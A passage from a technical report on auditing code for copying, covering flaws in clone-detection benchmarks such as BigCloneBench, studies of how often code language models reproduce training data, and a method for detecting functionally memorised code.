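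BigCloneBench became the standard training set for learned detectors largely because it was available. Neural networks need many labelled examples, and BigCloneBench offered millions from real projects. Svajlenko and colleagues described it as "ideal for evaluating semantic clone detectors" and knew of no other benchmark for that purpose. Many researchers now use a smaller version from CodeXGLUE, a set of machine-learning tasks on code. Heinze (2026), in *Zero-shot Evaluation of Deep Learning for Java Code Clone Detection*, counts 1,731,860 pairs in this version, drawn from only 9,126 methods. The average method therefore appears in about 380 pairs, so a model is probably tested on many of the methods it was trained on.

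### Clone pairs that do different things

In *BigCloneBench Considered Harmful for Machine Learning*, Krinke and Ragkhitwetsagul (2022) examined a sample of pairs from the lowest band and found that 86% were not clones. For their 2025 paper, they drew a stratified random sample, with some pairs from each of several subgroups, and examined 406 pairs by hand. They counted two methods as functionally similar if they achieve the same result or perform the same task, however they do it. By that standard, 93% of the pairs were mislabeled.

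Chance alone is unlikely to explain such a high rate, since the margin of error for a simple random sample of 406 would be about 2.5 percentage points. The definition is informal, so other people might accept a few more pairs, but the labels would still be unreliable unless they accepted a great many more.

Most of the labeling problems come from the judges' instructions, which allowed them to accept a method even if it also did unrelated things. For example, one method that uploads a file to a server counts as both copying a file and connecting to a server. It is therefore a "clone" of every other method in both groups, including any that copy a file as a minor step of a larger task. Other labels are mistakes. One method in the file-copying group only stores a piece of text in a table, and the text happens to be source code. Only 12% of the candidates had more than one judge, and for the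 first version, three judges reviewed 60,000 methods in 216 hours, or about 13 seconds per method.

Detectors trained on BigCloneBench often report F1 scores above 0.9 on it, which Krinke and Ragkhitwetsagul take as a sign that the models have learned quirks of the dataset. Of all its labelled pairs, 97% are clones, so answering "clone" every time would give an F1 of 0.98. In the CodeXGLUE test set, only 14% of pairs are clones and the same strategy gives 0.24, so a model that scores 0.94 has certainly learned something, but it may have learned to spot library calls. The search used to find file-copying methods for the benchmark looked for calls such as `FileUtils.copyFile`, and a model could match many of the labels by grouping methods that contain the same calls. Krinke and Ragkhitwetsagul reviewed 179 papers that use BigCloneBench and found that bad labels threaten results about semantic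 clones in more than 70% of them.

Svajlenko and Roy, two of the benchmark's creators, published a retrospective and roadmap for it immediately after the 2022 criticism, in the same IEEE workshop proceedings. The benchmark was designed to have judges decide whether one method does a stated job, because this is easier than deciding whether two methods are clones, which people often disagree about. Where several judges had labelled the same method, at least one disagreed 14.5% of the time, and from this the creators estimated that at least 15% of the clones were subjective or wrong. Their 15% is far from the critics' 93% mainly because the two groups used different criteria. The judges decided whether each method contains the functionality somewhere, while Krinke and Ragkhitwetsagul asked whether the two methods do the same thing overall.

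Krinke and Ragkhitwetsagul still consider BigCloneBench valid for measuring recall on Type 1 to 3 clones, whose definitions require only similar text. An auditor can therefore use it to learn how many near-copies in Java a tool would miss, but its Type 4 scores are of little use.

### Other sources of clone pairs

SemanticCloneBench takes its pairs from Stack Overflow, assuming that two correct answers to the same question do the same thing. Its creators removed pairs with similar text and had two judges check the rest, which left 4,000 pairs, including 1,000 in Java. The benchmark contains only clones, so Heinze, like earlier researchers, made non-clones by combining code from different pairs. These are fairly easy to recognize, because code about unrelated questions tends to use different words and libraries. The benchmark is a reasonable stand-in for short snippets that an agent might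 adapt from the web. But people who answer a question can read the earlier answers, so nobody knows which pairs were written independently.

CodeNet is a large collection of programs from the programming contest sites AIZU and AtCoder. Two accepted solutions to the same problem count as clones, and solutions to different problems count as non-clones. Solutions are accepted based on the contest's own tests, so the labels are much more trustworthy than BigCloneBench's, though Zhu and colleagues explain why they aren't perfect. For example, the input for a problem may be guaranteed to be a single line. A program that handles only one line and a program that handles several can then both be accepted, and they count as clones. A language model that hasn't seen the problem statement might reasonably call them different.

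CodeNet is most useful to an audit as a source of separate solutions to the same task. Most contestants presumably write their own code, so comparing their solutions shows how much similarity a task produces without copying. However, contest programs are small and self-contained. Code in a large project has to follow the project's conventions and call its libraries, so independent solutions there are probably more alike.

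The clones in GPTCloneBench are new versions of code from SemanticCloneBench, written by OpenAI's GPT-3. Of these benchmarks, it is the closest to source-conditioned rewriting, because the model had the original code in its prompt. But GPT-3 is several generations old, and it wrote isolated functions without being able to run or repair them.

GPTCloneBench is also a poor sample of the code that models write in practice. *An Exploratory Study on LLM-Generated Code and Comments in Code Repositories* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2026) ran detectors of AI-written code on eight open-source projects and found that most of the flagged code had no clone in GPTCloneBench. This is weak evidence, because nobody knows which of the flagged code a model wrote. The flagged share fell between 2021 and 2025, even though developers were using models more, and much of the flagged code was in tests. These detectors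 flag predictable text, so they may have flagged repetitive code that people wrote.

Two smaller Java datasets are useful for checking whether a detector detects methods that behave alike. Researchers built FEMPD by grouping methods with the same input and output types, running tests to find those that behaved alike, and then judging the pairs by hand. SeSaMe contains pairs of methods with similar documentation comments, taken from large open-source projects. People graded how similar the methods in each pair were in their goals, operations and effects.

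### Learned detectors on unfamiliar code

Heinze trained five learned detectors, including CodeBERT and similar models, on the CodeXGLUE version of BigCloneBench. They had F1 scores between 0.93 and 0.95 on that benchmark's test pairs. He then ran them on four other sets without further training, and their average F1 fell from 0.94 to 0.53. The table compares their scores with those of the line-based detector NiCad and a program that labels every pair a clone.

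| Test set | Pairs that are clones | Always "clone" | Five learned detectors | NiCad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SemanticCloneBench | 50% | 0.67 | 0.41–0.63 | 0.04 |
| CodeNet | 50% | 0.67 | 0.28–0.64 | 0.04 |
| FEMPD | 61% | 0.76 | 0.50–0.76 | 0.28 |
| SeSaMe | 11% | 0.19 | 0.16–0.57 | 0.63 |

On SemanticCloneBench and CodeNet, every learned detector had a lower F1 than the baseline that labels every pair a clone. Their answers were still better than random guesses. On SemanticCloneBench, for example, 78% of the pairs UniXcoder reported were clones, compared with 50% expected by chance, but it found only 53% of all the clones. CodeBERT had the opposite problem on SeSaMe. It found 94% of the clones by reporting about two-thirds of all the pairs, so only 15% of its reports were correct. Bad training labels may be part of the reason, since models trained on BigCloneBench learn to treat methods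 that share one minor step as clones.

NiCad missed nearly all the clones in SemanticCloneBench and CodeNet, because the text of the paired pieces differs too much for it to match them. But every pair it reported in those two sets and in SeSaMe was a real clone. These results used a fixed 70% similarity threshold. Heinze also compared the detectors across a range of thresholds, and concluded that NiCad did better than the learned detectors on unfamiliar code, though no detector was best everywhere.

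On FEMPD, 62% of the method pairs NiCad reported as clones were correct, barely above the 61% expected by chance. The non-clones in that set are probably harder to tell from clones, because the researchers had selected methods with matching types and similar behaviour. For such methods, similar text is almost no evidence that they behave identically.

### Language models on seven datasets

Zhu and colleagues built seven datasets to test whether language models are equally accurate on code from different sources. The main one has 700 clone pairs and 700 non-clone pairs of Java programs from CodeNet. A second has the same number of each from BigCloneBench. Two more Java datasets, one from each source, allow a comparison at each level of similarity. The other three contain C, C++ and Python programs from CodeNet.

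To keep the comparison fair, they matched the two main datasets on textual similarity. They replaced the names in each program and counted the fewest tokens that one would have to add, delete or change to turn program A into program B. If that number is d(A, B), the similarity is

(max(|A|, |B|) − d(A, B)) / max(|A|, |B|),

where |A| and |B| are the programs' lengths in tokens. Two programs of 100 tokens that are 30 edits apart have a similarity of 0.7.

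OpenAI's o3-mini got the best result on CodeNet, an F1 of 0.94, with the prompt about identical problems. All the pairs it reported as clones were clones, and it found 89% of the clones in the test. The programming language made little difference. On BigCloneBench, the same model and prompt scored only about 0.22. The next table shows the share of clones each model found among the pairs with the least similar text (similarity below 0.2), using the prompt that found the most for that model.

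| Model | CodeNet | BigCloneBench |
|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 90% | 0.7% |
| GPT-4o | 76% | 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 67% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 98% | 52% |
| Mistral 7B | 97% | 47% |

Zhu and colleagues' figures don't establish their conclusion that high accuracy on contest programs doesn't carry over to open-source software. The conclusion may be true, but the benchmark's labels could be wrong. If about 93% of BigCloneBench's low-similarity clones are mislabelled, a model that judged behaviour perfectly would classify only about 7% of them as clones. The two studies measure similarity differently, so 7% is a rough guide, but the OpenAI models are much closer to it than Llama and Mistral, which classified about half as clones. If the labels are wrong this often, a better model could easily get a worse score. Zhu and colleagues rank Mistral as the best model on BigCloneBench, but it may have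 made more mistakes than o3-mini. Finding out would require relabelling the pairs.

The consistency results also need careful reading. Llama often changed its verdict on a pair between runs, but its F1 moved by only about 0.03 because it made about the same number of mistakes each time, on different pairs. A stable F1 is of little help to an auditor, who has to act on the verdict about one particular pair. Lowering the temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's answers are, usually made little difference to consistency.

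### What a benchmark for audits would need

An auditor needs a detector that, alone or combined with other evidence, reports copies but not independent solutions. But the "clones" in CodeNet are mostly independent solutions, and a detector with a perfect score on it would report all of them.

A benchmark for audits would therefore have to record how each piece of code came to exist. To cover copying during a task, researchers could give an agent the original code and keep the session record. GPTCloneBench comes closest to this, but only for single functions. It is harder to establish the origin of code that comes from a model's weights, because a session record doesn't show what was in the training data. Researchers could train two models that differ only in whether their training data included the source, but this would be very expensive with large models.

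The code should also come from current agents working in real projects. An agent may spread one copied function over several files, adapt it to the project's libraries and rewrite parts of it when a test fails. Pairs of isolated functions don't capture these changes. The benchmark would need regular updates, since a detector that detects GPT-3's rewrites may miss those of a 2026 model.

The negatives should be independent solutions of the same task, because the choice of negatives can change the score a lot. For example, a detector might find 30 of the 40 copies in a benchmark that also has 40 negatives. If the negatives are programs for unrelated tasks, it might raise no false alarms and have a precision of 100%. If they are independent solutions of the same tasks, it might report 20 of them as copies, and its precision would be 30/50, or 60%. Its recall is the same in both cases, but only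 the 60% accounts for independent solutions that it mistakes for copies.

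## Measuring text copied from training data

Published figures for how often language models repeat code from their training data range from about 0.01% to more than 50%. The models differ, but much of the gap comes from mixing up two measurements. In an extraction study, researchers give a model the start of a training file and check whether its continuation matches the file. In an observation study, they collect code that a model wrote in ordinary use and search for it in the training data.

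### Extraction and observation

Lemley and Cooper (2026), in *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models*, describe memorisation as a property of a trained model and extraction as its observable consequence. The usual extraction test checks for discoverable memorisation, as Xiong, Zhao and colleagues (2025) call it in *The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs*. The researcher splits a passage from the training data into a prefix p and a suffix s, and gives the model only p. The model then continues by greedy decoding, choosing the most probable token at each step. If the output is exactly s, the passage counts as discoverably memorised.

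This test can count code as memorised when it wasn't. Suppose `sum_even` is in the training data, and the prefix ends just after `if x % 2 == 0:`. Almost any competent model would continue with `total += x` and `return total`, whether or not it had seen the function before. The test can also miss code that the model did memorise, since a single renamed variable makes the output fail the test.

Extraction and observation rates have different denominators. Suppose a model can complete 500 of 1,000 widely copied passages from their openings, so its extraction rate on those passages is 50%. If 10 of the 100,000 completions its users request repeat training code, its observation rate is 0.01%. Converting one rate to the other requires knowing how often users type the opening of a memorised passage. Neither rate is the probability that a particular match in an audit is a copy, because that also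 depends on how often independently written code would match.

### Copilot in ordinary use

The best-known observation study is Albert Ziegler's *GitHub Copilot research recitation* (GitHub, 2021). Nearly 300 GitHub employees had been using Copilot, the company's code completion tool, in their daily work. Ziegler took all 453,780 Python suggestions they received up to 7 May 2021 and searched the training data for matching runs of at least 60 "words". He counted punctuation marks as words and ignored layout, so 60 words is about six lines of code. A matching run could include code that the user had already typed.

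The search flagged 473 suggestions, or about 0.1%. Removing near-duplicates left 185. Ziegler then excluded 144 that he didn't consider quotations, including repetitive text, lists of prime numbers and the standard way to use a popular library. He called the remaining 41 "recitations". That is one recitation for every ten "user weeks" (95% confidence interval 7 to 13), where a user week is a calendar week in which one person used Copilot on Python.

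The result depends a good deal on the manual sorting. Counting all 185 distinct matches would give a rate of about one every two user weeks. GitHub had an interest in a low number, but it released the matches so that others could sort them differently.

All 41 recitations matched at least ten files in the training data, and 35 matched more than a hundred. One was the text of the GNU General Public License, a copyleft licence, which appeared more than 700,000 times in training. Recitations also tended to come near the start of a file, where Copilot had little context to work from. An auditor who found one of these matches would have a long list of possible sources and might have no way to choose between them.

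### Clones in predicted Java code

Ciniselli, Pascarella and Bavota (2022), in *To What Extent do Deep Learning-based Code Recommenders Generate Predictions by Cloning*, tested a small model for which they had all the training data. They removed blocks of two to six lines from Java methods the model hadn't seen and asked it to fill the gaps. Then they used Simian, a line-based clone detector, to compare the predictions with the training data. This method is closer to observation than to extraction because the prompts were new to the model, although no developer was using it.

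About 10% of the predictions were Type 1 clones of training code, and about 80% were Type 2 clones. Both rates fell quickly as predictions got longer. For one version of the model, the Type 1 rate was 12.5% for all predictions, 2.3% for those of at least three lines and 0.1% for those of at least five. The Type 2 rate fell to about 2.5% at five lines.

The 80% figure is weak evidence of copying. Two lines of Java are often only about 20 tokens long, and Gabel and Su's figures show that accidental matches of that length are common when names are allowed to differ.

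Ciniselli and colleagues' experiment doesn't support their conclusion that tools such as Copilot, which can write whole functions, are very unlikely to copy from their training data. The model they tested was tiny by later standards, and it filled in the missing code correctly only about 3% of the time. Larger models repeated much longer passages from their training data.

### Extraction from open models

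Yang, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Unveiling Memorization in Code Models*, prompted the code model CodeParrot with only the marker that opens a new file. This is untargeted extraction, because the prompt doesn't aim for any particular passage. They collected 20,000 outputs of up to 512 tokens and used Simian to find Type 1 clones of training code at least six lines long. About 57% of the outputs contained one, and the longest clone was 60 lines.

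When a model has no code to continue, it writes what usually comes at the top of a file. Yang and colleagues sorted a random sample of 381 copied snippets and found licence or copyright notices in 216, import statements in 129 and method definitions in only 39. When they prompted the model with function headers from files it hadn't seen, which is closer to real use, the share of copied snippets containing program logic rose from 63% to 80%. The original 20,000 outputs also contained sensitive information that appears in the training data, including 914 email addresses and 25 secret keys.

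*Traces of Memorisation in Large Language Models for Code* (Al-Kaswan, Izadi and van Deursen, 2023) reports that CodeGen-16B-Mono, the largest model tested, reproduced 47% of the passages in the main test, all of which a smaller version of the same model had already reproduced. The figure is therefore weak evidence about training data in general. The researchers took 150-token passages from Python files with at least five copies on GitHub and gave the first 100 tokens of each to CodeGen-2B-Mono, which has about 2.8 billion parameters. They kept 1,000 passages for which it produced the last 50 tokens exactly. In the main test, each model got only the middle 50 tokens and had to produce the last 50.

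Salerno, Al-Kaswan and Izadi (2025), in *How Much Do Code Language Models Remember?*, skipped that screening. They sampled 1,000 Java passages from StarCoder2's training data, each with more than three duplicates. Given 250 tokens, the 15-billion-parameter version produced the next 50 exactly for 54.9% of the passages. They then fine-tuned the model, training it further on a smaller set of 20,000 Java files. Afterwards it completed only 23.5% of the original passages.

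The text may still be in the weights after that drop, which shows only that the same prompts no longer make the model reproduce it. Xiong and colleagues describe an attack in which further training made a model leak more of its original training data.

Fine-tuning also reduced the copying of licence notices more than the copying of program logic. With 100-token prompts, the 15-billion-parameter model's copying rate fell from 76% to 12% for licence notices and from 35% to 16% for program logic. The notices and logic were separate passages, so the figures don't show the model copying a function without its notice. But an auditor shouldn't assume that a copied function will include its licence notice.

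Salerno and colleagues also ran an approximate control by testing the models, before fine-tuning, on passages from the new files, which had been filtered to remove near-duplicates of StarCoder2's training files. The 15-billion-parameter model still completed 30.0% of the most duplicated passages from 100 tokens and, judging by their figures, about 41% from 250 tokens. That isn't far below the 54.9% for code that was definitely in the training data.

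There are two likely reasons. A filter that compares whole files can leave in a licence notice that also appears in thousands of other files, so the model may have seen many of these passages in training. Java is also repetitive enough that a good model can often predict the next few lines. The two sets of passages differ in other ways, so the gap of about 14 percentage points isn't a clean measure of memorisation, but it shows that an extraction rate needs a baseline. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026) proposes measuring the probability a model assigns to comparable text from outside its training data, and counting a passage as extracted only if its probability is clearly higher.

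### Copyleft methods and striking similarity

In *On the Possibility of Breaking Copyleft Licenses When Reusing Code*, Colombo, Mariani and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-4-turbo, a commercial model whose training data is secret. They chose Java methods of at least ten lines from 146 popular copyleft projects, using versions from before the end of 2020 so that the model could have trained on them. They gave the model each method's signature (its name, inputs and output type) and descriptive comment, and asked five times for an implementation. They counted a method as suspicious if JPlag rated any of the five answers at least 70% similar to the original.

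Of 6,917 methods, 232 (3.35%) were suspicious. When the prompt also contained the rest of the original class, the share rose to 19.50%. Colombo and colleagues warn that copying could build on itself, because when a developer accepts one copied method, it becomes part of the model's context and makes another copied method more likely.

Part of the rise may come from the surrounding class rather than from memory. The rest of a class shows which fields and helper methods exist and how its author handles errors, so even someone who had never seen the missing method would write something closer to the original. The study did not test methods written after the model's training ended, which would have shown how much of the 19.50% comes from this context. The study probably also misses some copying. About 83% of the methods got a similarity of exactly zero, and JPlag can easily miss an edited copy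 of code this short.

One example is more convincing evidence of recall than any similarity score. The comment on a method called `minimumBribes` describes only counting how many people overtake a particular person. GPT-4-turbo wrote a version with 100% similarity that printed the same messages as the original, including "Too chaotic". Nothing in the comment or the signature suggests that phrase, so the model must have recalled it. However, the phrase comes from a popular programming exercise that thousands of people have solved and posted online, so the match is almost no evidence that this copyleft project was the source.

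An earlier benchmark, *CodeIPPrompt*, also prompts models with licensed code. Colombo and colleagues cite it as finding a probability above 50% for GPT-4. *CodeIPPrompt* counts a success if at least one of 50 sampled outputs scores above 0.5, which is much easier than reaching 0.7 in five attempts. If each output independently has a probability q of matching, the chance of at least one match in n attempts is 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ. For q = 1.4%, the chance is 7% in five attempts and 51% in 50.

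Xu and colleagues (2024), in *LiCoEval*, tried to set a similarity threshold that would indicate copying. They call two pieces of code strikingly similar when the resemblance is close enough to rule out independent creation. They ran an empirical study to find a reasonable cut-off and then tested 14 models. Even the top-performing models produced strikingly similar code in 0.88% to 2.01% of cases.

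This is a sensible way to choose a threshold, but it still can't tell an auditor which of several identical files was the source.

Xu and colleagues also checked whether the models gave correct licence information along with strikingly similar code. Most models didn't, and they did worst on copyleft code. A model generates a licence statement the same way as any other text, so an auditor needs to find the source file and read its licence.

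### The rates side by side

| Model | Prompt | Unit counted | Threshold | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot, 2021 | Employees' ordinary work | Python suggestions | 60 "words", then manual review | 41 in 453,780, or one per 10 user weeks |
| Small T5 model | Unseen Java method with a gap | Predictions of two or more lines | Type 1 | About 10% |
| Small T5 model | Unseen Java method with a gap | Predictions of two or more lines | Type 2 | About 80% |
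| CodeParrot, 1.5 billion parameters | Start-of-file marker only | Outputs of up to 512 tokens | Type 1, six lines | 57% |
| CodeGen-Mono, 16 billion | 50 tokens of a pre-screened passage | Passages | Next 50 tokens exact | 47% |
| StarCoder2, 15 billion | 250 tokens of a duplicated passage | Passages | Next 50 tokens exact | 54.9% |
| The same after fine-tuning | 250 tokens of a duplicated passage | Passages | Next 50 tokens exact | 23.5% |
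| GPT-4-turbo | Signature and comment | Methods, best of five answers | JPlag 70% | 3.35% |
| GPT-4-turbo | The same plus the rest of the class | Methods, best of five answers | JPlag 70% | 19.50% |
| Top-performing models among 14 | Requests for code | Generated code | Striking similarity | 0.88–2.01% |

Only the first row describes people doing their jobs. Its rate per suggestion is slightly too low, because Ziegler removed repeated suggestions from the 41 but not from the 453,780.

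### What moves the rate

Duplication in the training data has a large effect on how much a model copies. Salerno and colleagues could control duplication exactly in the files they used for fine-tuning. The table shows how often the 15-billion-parameter model, when given 100 tokens, completed passages from those files. The "before" column is calculated from their reported increases.

| Copies in the fine-tuning files | Before fine-tuning | After three passes through the files | Increase, in percentage points |
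|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.3% | 7.5% | 5.2 |
| 2 | 7.5% | 35.2% | 27.7 |
| 3 | 12.7% | 54.4% | 41.7 |
| More than 3 | 30.0% | 60.9% | 30.9 |

A second copy made the increase about five times as large. The "before" column rises too, so code that people copy often is also code that the model can already complete. A study that reports only the final rates would therefore overstate memorisation. For CodeParrot, Yang and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.80 between how often a snippet occurs in the training data and how often it occurs in the outputs. Removing duplicates before training should therefore reduce memorisation, and Xiong and colleagues cite a study of text models in which it cut memorised output by a factor of ten.

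Larger models generally repeat more of their training data. On the same 1,000 passages, CodeGen-Mono's rate rose from 10% with 350 million parameters to 47% with 16 billion. StarCoder2's rate rose less, from 48.3% with 3 billion parameters to 54.9% with 15 billion.

Prompt length can matter even more than model size. Al-Kaswan and colleagues chose passages for their benchmark that CodeGen-2B-Mono could complete from 100 tokens. Given only 50 tokens, it completed 30% of them. This helps explain why extraction rates are so much higher than Copilot's. A long excerpt from a training file identifies exactly which passage to continue, and people rarely type one by accident. They come close when they work on a copy of a popular project, because most of the surrounding code may be in the training data.

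Requiring a longer match lowers the measured rate of copying, as the results for Java predictions show. The rate also rises when the model can write more, because a longer output has more room for a match. When Yang and colleagues raised the output limit from 256 to 1,024 tokens, the number of different copied snippets in 20,000 CodeParrot outputs rose from 26,420 to 61,787. A rate per output is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the typical output length.

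Changing only the similarity threshold can change a result several-fold. In the GPT-4-turbo study, 3.35% of methods reached 70% similarity, but only 0.88% reached 100%. When the prompt included the rest of the class, the figures were 19.50% and 8.85%.

Greedy decoding can overstate how often a model copies a passage in normal use, because people usually run models with some randomness. Suppose a model gives each of the 50 tokens in a suffix a probability of 0.95. Greedy decoding will reproduce the suffix every time, but sampling each token according to its probability will reproduce it only about 8% of the time (0.95⁵⁰).

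The standard test can also underestimate memorisation. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from *The Great Gatsby*. The model's greedy output differed slightly from the book, so the passage would not count as memorised under the standard test. Yet when sampling, the model had a 14% chance of producing the exact passage, and at least a 36% chance of producing either it or one of two close variants. The paper is about prose, but near-copies probably matter at least as much in code, where names are easy to change.

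### Measuring current agents

All the models in the table are at least two generations old, and more recent evidence comes mainly from benchmarks. According to *Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models* (Meeus and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI withdrew its support for SWE-bench Verified after finding that frontier models reproduced the reference fixes word for word or nearly so. This agrees with Chen and colleagues' tests on the same benchmark. Current models can still recall specific code, but the benchmark uses famous tasks from famous projects, so these results don't show how often models reproduce training code in everyday work.

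It is hard to guess whether that rate is higher or lower than Copilot's in 2021. Current models are much larger, which should raise it. But they also receive far more of the user's project as context, which could lower it, because Copilot recited mostly when it had little context. Agents often create whole new files, though, and Copilot recited most at the top of a new file.

Repeating the Copilot study with a current agent would require changes to the design. An agent can also copy from files it reads, so the researcher would need the session records to exclude matches with anything the agent had opened or downloaded. Because an agent writes hundreds of lines at a time, it would also make more sense to count distinct matches per thousand new lines than to count suggestions.

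The sample would have to be large. If the true rate were one recitation per 11,000 outputs, as it roughly was for Copilot, a check of 1,000 outputs would have a more than 90% chance of finding none. As a rule of thumb, finding no matches in n independent outputs shows with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 3/n, so showing that a rate is below 0.01% would take around 30,000 outputs without a match. Even then, a textual detector wouldn't cover functions that the model had memorised and written out in different code.

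## Measuring logic reproduced in different code

A language model can learn what a function in its training data does and then write different code that does the same job. This counts as functional memorisation if a comparable model that never trained on the function fails to reproduce its behaviour. The comparison is necessary because matching behaviour alone is very weak evidence of copying.

### Why Type 4 clones are hard to interpret

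Two correct solutions to the same task behave alike whether or not one author copied the other. A detector that compared only test results would match every pair of the email checkers that Juergens and colleagues collected, even though student teams wrote them independently.

Independent programs match in text much less often than in behaviour. *How are functionally similar code clones syntactically different?* examined 2,800 Java and C solutions from Google Code Jam, a programming contest. Clone detectors found no complete-file matches between solutions to the same problem, and partial matches in under 16% of pairs. Matching behaviour is expected when programs perform the same task, but a long textual match needs another explanation.

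Type 4 clones have never had to come from a common source. Krinke and Ragkhitwetsagul quote a 1993 definition under which the author of a functionally identical clone may not know that the other function exists.

Matching behaviour is stronger evidence of copying when a task leaves room for arbitrary choices. Every correct sorting function returns the same list for a given input, but two programmers working independently are unlikely to choose the same table of commission rates. An auditor must therefore estimate how likely the match would be if the model had no access to the source.

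### Comparing code by running it

No algorithm can decide, for every pair of programs, whether they behave the same on all inputs. Testers instead run both programs on a sample of inputs and compare the outputs. Deissenboeck, Heinemann and colleagues tried this with random inputs in *Challenges of the Dynamic Detection of Functionally Similar Code Fragments* (2018). It worked well on the email checkers, but on five open-source Java systems the tool could run only about 28% of the code fragments. Many of the others needed objects that the tool couldn't construct, or files, databases and windows that were unavailable.

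Random inputs also produced false matches. One function removed spaces from the ends of a string, and another replaced unusual characters with escape codes. Both returned ordinary words unchanged, so they appeared to do the same thing. A good test has to run the code that makes a function different from others.

### Comparing models with and without the function

*Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models* (2021) introduced a way to separate memorisation from general ability in language models. *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization* (2026) restates the definition, which in words is:

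memorisation of x = average accuracy on x of models trained with x − average accuracy on x of models trained without x

Suppose models trained on a function complete it correctly 70% of the time, and models not trained on it do so 65% of the time. The memorisation score is the difference, only 0.05, because most of the success comes from general ability. Calculating these averages requires training many models, which is far too expensive for large ones.

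*Measuring memorization in RLHF for code completion* (Pappu, Porter and colleagues, 2024) uses a definition that takes less compute because it compares only two models. An example counts as memorised if a model trained on it can complete it from its opening and a control model trained on everything else can't. This rules out completions that any good code model would get right. The definition requires a new control model for every example, so the researchers instead used a single control that wasn't trained on any of the tested examples.

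Pappu and colleagues looked for near-copies of the text. *Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models*, by Meeus and colleagues, applies the same idea to behaviour. Let x be a training function, t the version written by the target model, which trained on x, and r the version written by a reference model, which ideally did not. The target has functionally memorised x if three conditions hold:

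1. F(x, t) ≥ 0.8, so the target's version behaves like the original.
2. BLEU(x, t) < 0.75, so its text is different.
3. F(x, r) < 0.8, so the reference model's version does not behave like the original.

BLEU measures how many runs of one to four tokens two texts share, and it is 1 for identical texts. F is functional similarity, the share of test inputs on which two functions produce the same output:

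F(x, y) = (1/N) Σₖ 1[Exec(x, Iₖ) = Exec(y, Iₖ)]

Here N is the number of inputs, and the bracket is 1 if the outputs on input Iₖ are the same and 0 if they differ. An input includes everything the function reads, such as its arguments, global settings and files. The output, Exec, includes the return value, any error, printed text, changes to objects and files, and the calls the function makes to other code. All of these must match, apart from tiny rounding differences. The threshold of 0.8 allows some minor differences, such as in how a function handles invalid inputs.

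### How an agent tests a function

Most functions in real projects can't run by themselves, because they depend on other code. Meeus and colleagues used a coding agent, Claude Code with Opus 4.7, to solve this problem. For each training function, the agent follows these steps:

1. It reads the function and the file it came from, then designs ten inputs that together should reach every branch. It must not look at the models' versions yet, so that they can't influence the choice.
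2. It builds an environment in which the function can run. It replaces missing databases, web services and helper functions with mocks, which are stand-ins that return plausible values and record each call.
3. It runs the original and both models' versions on every input, with a fresh copy of the environment each time.
4. If the outputs are too uniform, it goes back and improves the inputs or mocks. A mock that always returns nothing, for example, can send every input down the same branch.

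A result counts only if the original function runs on at least eight inputs, produces at least two different outputs, and executes at least 80% of its lines across those inputs. About 90% of functions met these conditions, but only about 80% in Rust. The agent took roughly two minutes per Python function and a little over four per Rust function.

Simpler methods failed on most functions. In one of the Python datasets, only 2.2% of functions met the conditions when run alone on inputs written by Opus 4.7. When the same model also wrote the missing set-up code and had one chance to correct it, the share rose to 12.8%. With the full agent, 90.2% of functions met the conditions.

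Requiring only two different outputs is a weak safeguard. If a function returns False on eight inputs and True on two, a version that always returns False scores 0.8 and passes. The agent has instructions to check that the matching outputs cover meaningfully different behaviour, but this depends on its judgement. Scores also differ somewhat between agents. The correlation between scores from Claude Code with Opus 4.7 and OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.5 was 0.79, which is good agreement for such an open-ended task, but an auditor should still rerun any case that matters.

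### One function on ten inputs

One Python function in the study calculates a commission rate from a city and a sales volume. It has rates for the Bulgarian cities of Sofia, Varna and Plovdiv, and raises an error if the city is unknown or the sales are negative. The models saw only its first line:

```python
def calculate_commission_rate(city: str, sales_volume: float) -> float:
```

The original stores pairs of thresholds and rates for each city and loops through them. The target model, OLMo-3 32B, wrote a table of rates and a chain of `if` and `elif` statements. The two texts have a BLEU score of just 0.26. The reference model made up rates for four American cities and returned 0 for anywhere else.

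Meeus and colleagues report a functional similarity of 0.8 for the target and 0 for the reference. The ten inputs below are illustrative, not the ones their agent used, but they give the same scores.

| City and sales | Original | Target | Reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sofia, 800 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0 |
| Sofia, 5,000 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0 |
| Sofia, 20,000 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0 |
| Varna, 300 | 0.045 | 0.045 | 0 |
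| Varna, 1,000 | 0.075 | 0.075 | 0 |
| Varna, 12,000 | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0 |
| Plovdiv, 500 | 0.055 | 0.055 | 0 |
| Plovdiv, 9,000 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0 |
| Burgas, 300 | Error | 0 | 0 |
| Varna, −50 | Error | 0.045 | 0 |

The target matches the original on eight of ten inputs and the reference on none, so the function meets all three conditions. The target only just passes, and both mismatches occur because it leaves out the error checks. If the agent had chosen three invalid inputs instead of two, the target would have scored 0.7 and the function wouldn't have counted as memorised.

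This is still strong evidence that the target model learned these rates from its training data, because nothing in the prompt mentions Bulgaria. It is much weaker evidence about which file they came from, because Meeus and colleagues found at least three other functions in the training data with very similar logic but different structure. The model could have learned the rates from any of them.

### How often it happened

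Meeus and colleagues tested four open models. The reference for each was a checkpoint, a copy of the model saved earlier in its training, except for StarCoder, whose reference was the base model it was built on. They took functions of 10 to 50 lines from the data each model was trained on after its reference was saved. Another language model then selected the functions that seemed to contain meaningful logic, such as business rules a company would want to keep private. Most datasets supplied 5,000 such functions. They prompted the models with each function's signature and up to 250 tokens of the code before it, using greedy decoding.

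| Target model | Languages | Functionally memorised |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3 32B | Python, Java, C, Rust, Go | 1.0–3.4% |
| OLMo-3 7B | Python, Java, C, Rust, Go | 0.7–2.8% |
| StarCoder 15B | Python | 0.3–0.5% |
| CrystalCoder 7B | Python | 0.3–0.5% |

The two OLMo-3 models trained on the same data, and the larger one had rates 20–70% higher. OLMo-3 32B had a rate of 3.4% in C and Rust and 1.7% in Java and Go. StarCoder and CrystalCoder are older and weaker, so their rates may have been low partly because they wrote less working code.

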